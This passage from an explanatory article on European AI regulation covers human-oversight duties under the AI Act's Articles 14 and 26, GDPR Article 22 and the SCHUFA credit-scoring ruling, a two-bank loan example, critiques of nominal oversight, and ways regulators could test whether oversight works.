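Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", because an override button is useless to an employee whose manager forbids its use. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using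 such a system at the workplace.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. An organisation with no other way of doing the work will find it hard to suspend use, and Article 26 does not expressly require it to keep a manual procedure ready.

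The article also sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per person. It lets deployers organise their own resources, so "necessary support" could mean a great deal or almost nothing until regulators or courts interpret it.

### Which generative AI systems the rules cover

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and a system's classification depends mainly on its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. The first covers safety components and products, such as some medical devices, that already need an independent assessment under EU product law. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, exam marking, credit assessment, public benefits, policing and assistance to judges. A language model is therefore high-risk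 when used to rank job applicants, but not when used to write the company newsletter.

The Act exempts some systems in the listed fields if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do narrow or preparatory tasks. In the benefits office described at the start, a model that converts applications into a common format might be exempt, but one that recommends whom to refuse would not be. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

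The caseworker's signature on each decision would not change this. The draft guidelines contain no exemption for systems whose output a person reviews, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The same analysis warns that an organisation can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. An employer that builds such an agent on a general chatbot could then have to meet Article 14 itself.

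General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because people can use them for almost anything. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft as treating such a system as high-risk unless its documentation consistently limits or excludes high-risk uses, and calls this a "very significant expansion" of the rules. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would probably not be enough if the provider's advertising showed the chatbot screening job applicants.

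Even on that reading, the rules would not cover most of the incidents described so far. Jason Lemkin's coding agent, Yue's email agent and the GPT-4o users who grew attached to the model were not engaged in any listed use. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, which probably includes OpenAI's hacking tests. For such systems, European law provides other powers, including the Commission's power to recall general-purpose models, but no right to a stop button.

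One duty, in Article 4, does apply to organisations that use ordinary chatbots. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to "take measures to support" its development and do not have to guarantee any particular level.

### A later start, and unfinished standards

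Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit and recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
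| Other systems already on the market at the start date | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row could matter for years. A supplier that puts a loan-assessment system for banks on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Language model products change often, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. But the rule gives suppliers a reason to put off improvements that would bring their system under the Act.

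The amendment also moved machinery, where the emergency stop originated, out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications, which help providers show that they comply. In July, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced the first one for the AI Act in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard covers quality management, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

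The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it on 7 August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted comments until 7 October. Its table of contents is more specific than Article 14, with clauses on how quickly people must react, overload, cases where nobody could intervene in real time, and both awareness of automation bias and testing for it. It also lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions.

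The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. The Commission extended the consultation on its classification guidelines to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission still has to issue separate guidance on the requirements themselves and on deployers' duties. Until then, companies can consult national advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

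### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as an automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

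Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could have an employee sign each decision and argue that the article no longer applied. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2018, which require the human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

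The Court of Justice ruled on a less obvious case in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person identified as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lenders made the decisions. OQ complained unsuccessfully to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, then went to court.

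In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit agency such as SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation of the logic behind the score, and the lender generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

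The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the case went back to the German court to establish how much the score had mattered and whether an exception applied. The outcome depends largely on how lenders use the score, which SCHUFA does not control, so the same score could count as an automated decision at one bank and as a piece of evidence at another.

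This is the closest European law comes to distinguishing between using a system and being directed by it. The test is what the recipient does with the output, regardless of who signs the decision letter. The distinction remains unclear because the Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it, and frequent agreement with the score does not by itself show whether the lender checked the files.

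Two later rulings developed the approach. On 21 December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA test to an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. An adviser made the final decision on each jobseeker, but the court did not treat this as decisive and sent the case back to establish how far the estimate determined the result. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the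 interests on both sides.

### The same loan at two banks

Suppose two banks buy the same software, which uses a language model to read an applicant's documents and write a one-page assessment with a recommendation. Marta, a self-employed translator, applies to both for a €20,000 loan. The model recommends refusal because her income has fallen for three months.

At the first bank, the loan officer has 40 minutes for the file and access to all the documents. She notices that a regular client pays late every spring, phones Marta, and confirms that €9,000 in invoices is due within weeks. She can approve loans of up to €30,000 without asking anyone, so she approves this one. Article 22 probably does not apply, because the software pointed out the fall in income but the officer made the decision. It would still have been her decision if she had found no outstanding invoices and refused.

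At the second bank, the officer has three minutes and sees only the recommendation and its closing paragraph. He needs a regional manager's approval to depart from the recommendation, and every departure counts against his branch. He refuses the loan and his name is on the letter, but he had no means of reaching a different answer. Under SCHUFA, the assessment itself is very likely an automated decision, so its supplier must fall within one of the exceptions. If the supplier relies on the contract or on consent, Marta can demand human intervention, but that will help her only if the request reaches somebody with more time and authority than the officer who refused her.

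The AI Act would treat both copies of the software as high-risk. Even if the provider had met every point of Article 14, the second bank would breach Article 26 once the rules apply, because it assigned oversight to someone without authority or support. Giving him permission to overrule the model would not be enough, because with three minutes and no documents he could only guess.

### Green's objection and the moral crumple zone

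Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that such rules work at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two faults. First, people cannot provide the required oversight because they are poor at judging an algorithm's output and knowing when to override it. Second, the appearance of oversight makes it acceptable to use flawed or controversial algorithms that governments might otherwise have had to reject. Agencies and vendors can then promote a system's accuracy and, when it fails, blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

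The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this shift of blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator takes the blame to protect the technological system. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' errors, although automation had limited what the operators could see and do. The officer at the second bank is in the same position. If the model turns out to discriminate against self-employed women, the bank can blame him because his name is on every refusal.

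Green's criticism applies more strongly to the GDPR than to the AI Act. Adding a person can take a decision outside the Article 22 restriction, which gives companies a reason to employ a nominal reviewer. The SCHUFA judgment makes that tactic riskier but does not rule it out. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system remains high-risk when a person is added, and the provider must still show that it is accurate. Article 26 also shifts some of the blame back to the employer, since a bank that gave its officer no authority has breached its own duty.

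However, neither law requires the "institutional oversight" that Green proposes instead. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the idea promising. The demand for evidence is the proposal's best part, and a regulator could also apply it to private companies.

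### How a regulator could test oversight

The reply to Green is that a regulator can find out whether oversight works if it looks beyond the written procedure. Staffing is the easiest part to check. Suppose a bank receives 1,200 assessments a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes, for a total of 400 hours. If five officers each spend 32 hours a week on files, they have 160 hours, or eight minutes per assessment. The bank could not credibly claim that they review every file properly, even if its written policy requires them to.

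Override rates are harder to interpret. A rate of zero over thousands of varied cases is a warning, but any other rate is ambiguous in the same way as Claude Code's approval rate. The regulator should therefore also ask how often officers catch errors planted in test cases. If they catch only 8 of 50, the bank should not count their review as a safeguard. The law should not set a minimum override rate, because staff could meet it by rejecting good assessments.

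A regulator can also check officers' authority by asking how often managers reversed an officer's override, how long consent took, and whether officers who often disagreed received worse appraisals. It can ask for a drill in which an officer reports a fault and the bank has to suspend the system. The drill would show how long the suspension took and whether loan applications were still processed.

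The six months of logs that Article 26 requires would contain some of this evidence, such as the number of cases and overrides, if the software records them. They would not show that an officer stopped disagreeing after a manager complained, so an inspector would also have to talk to the officers without their managers present.
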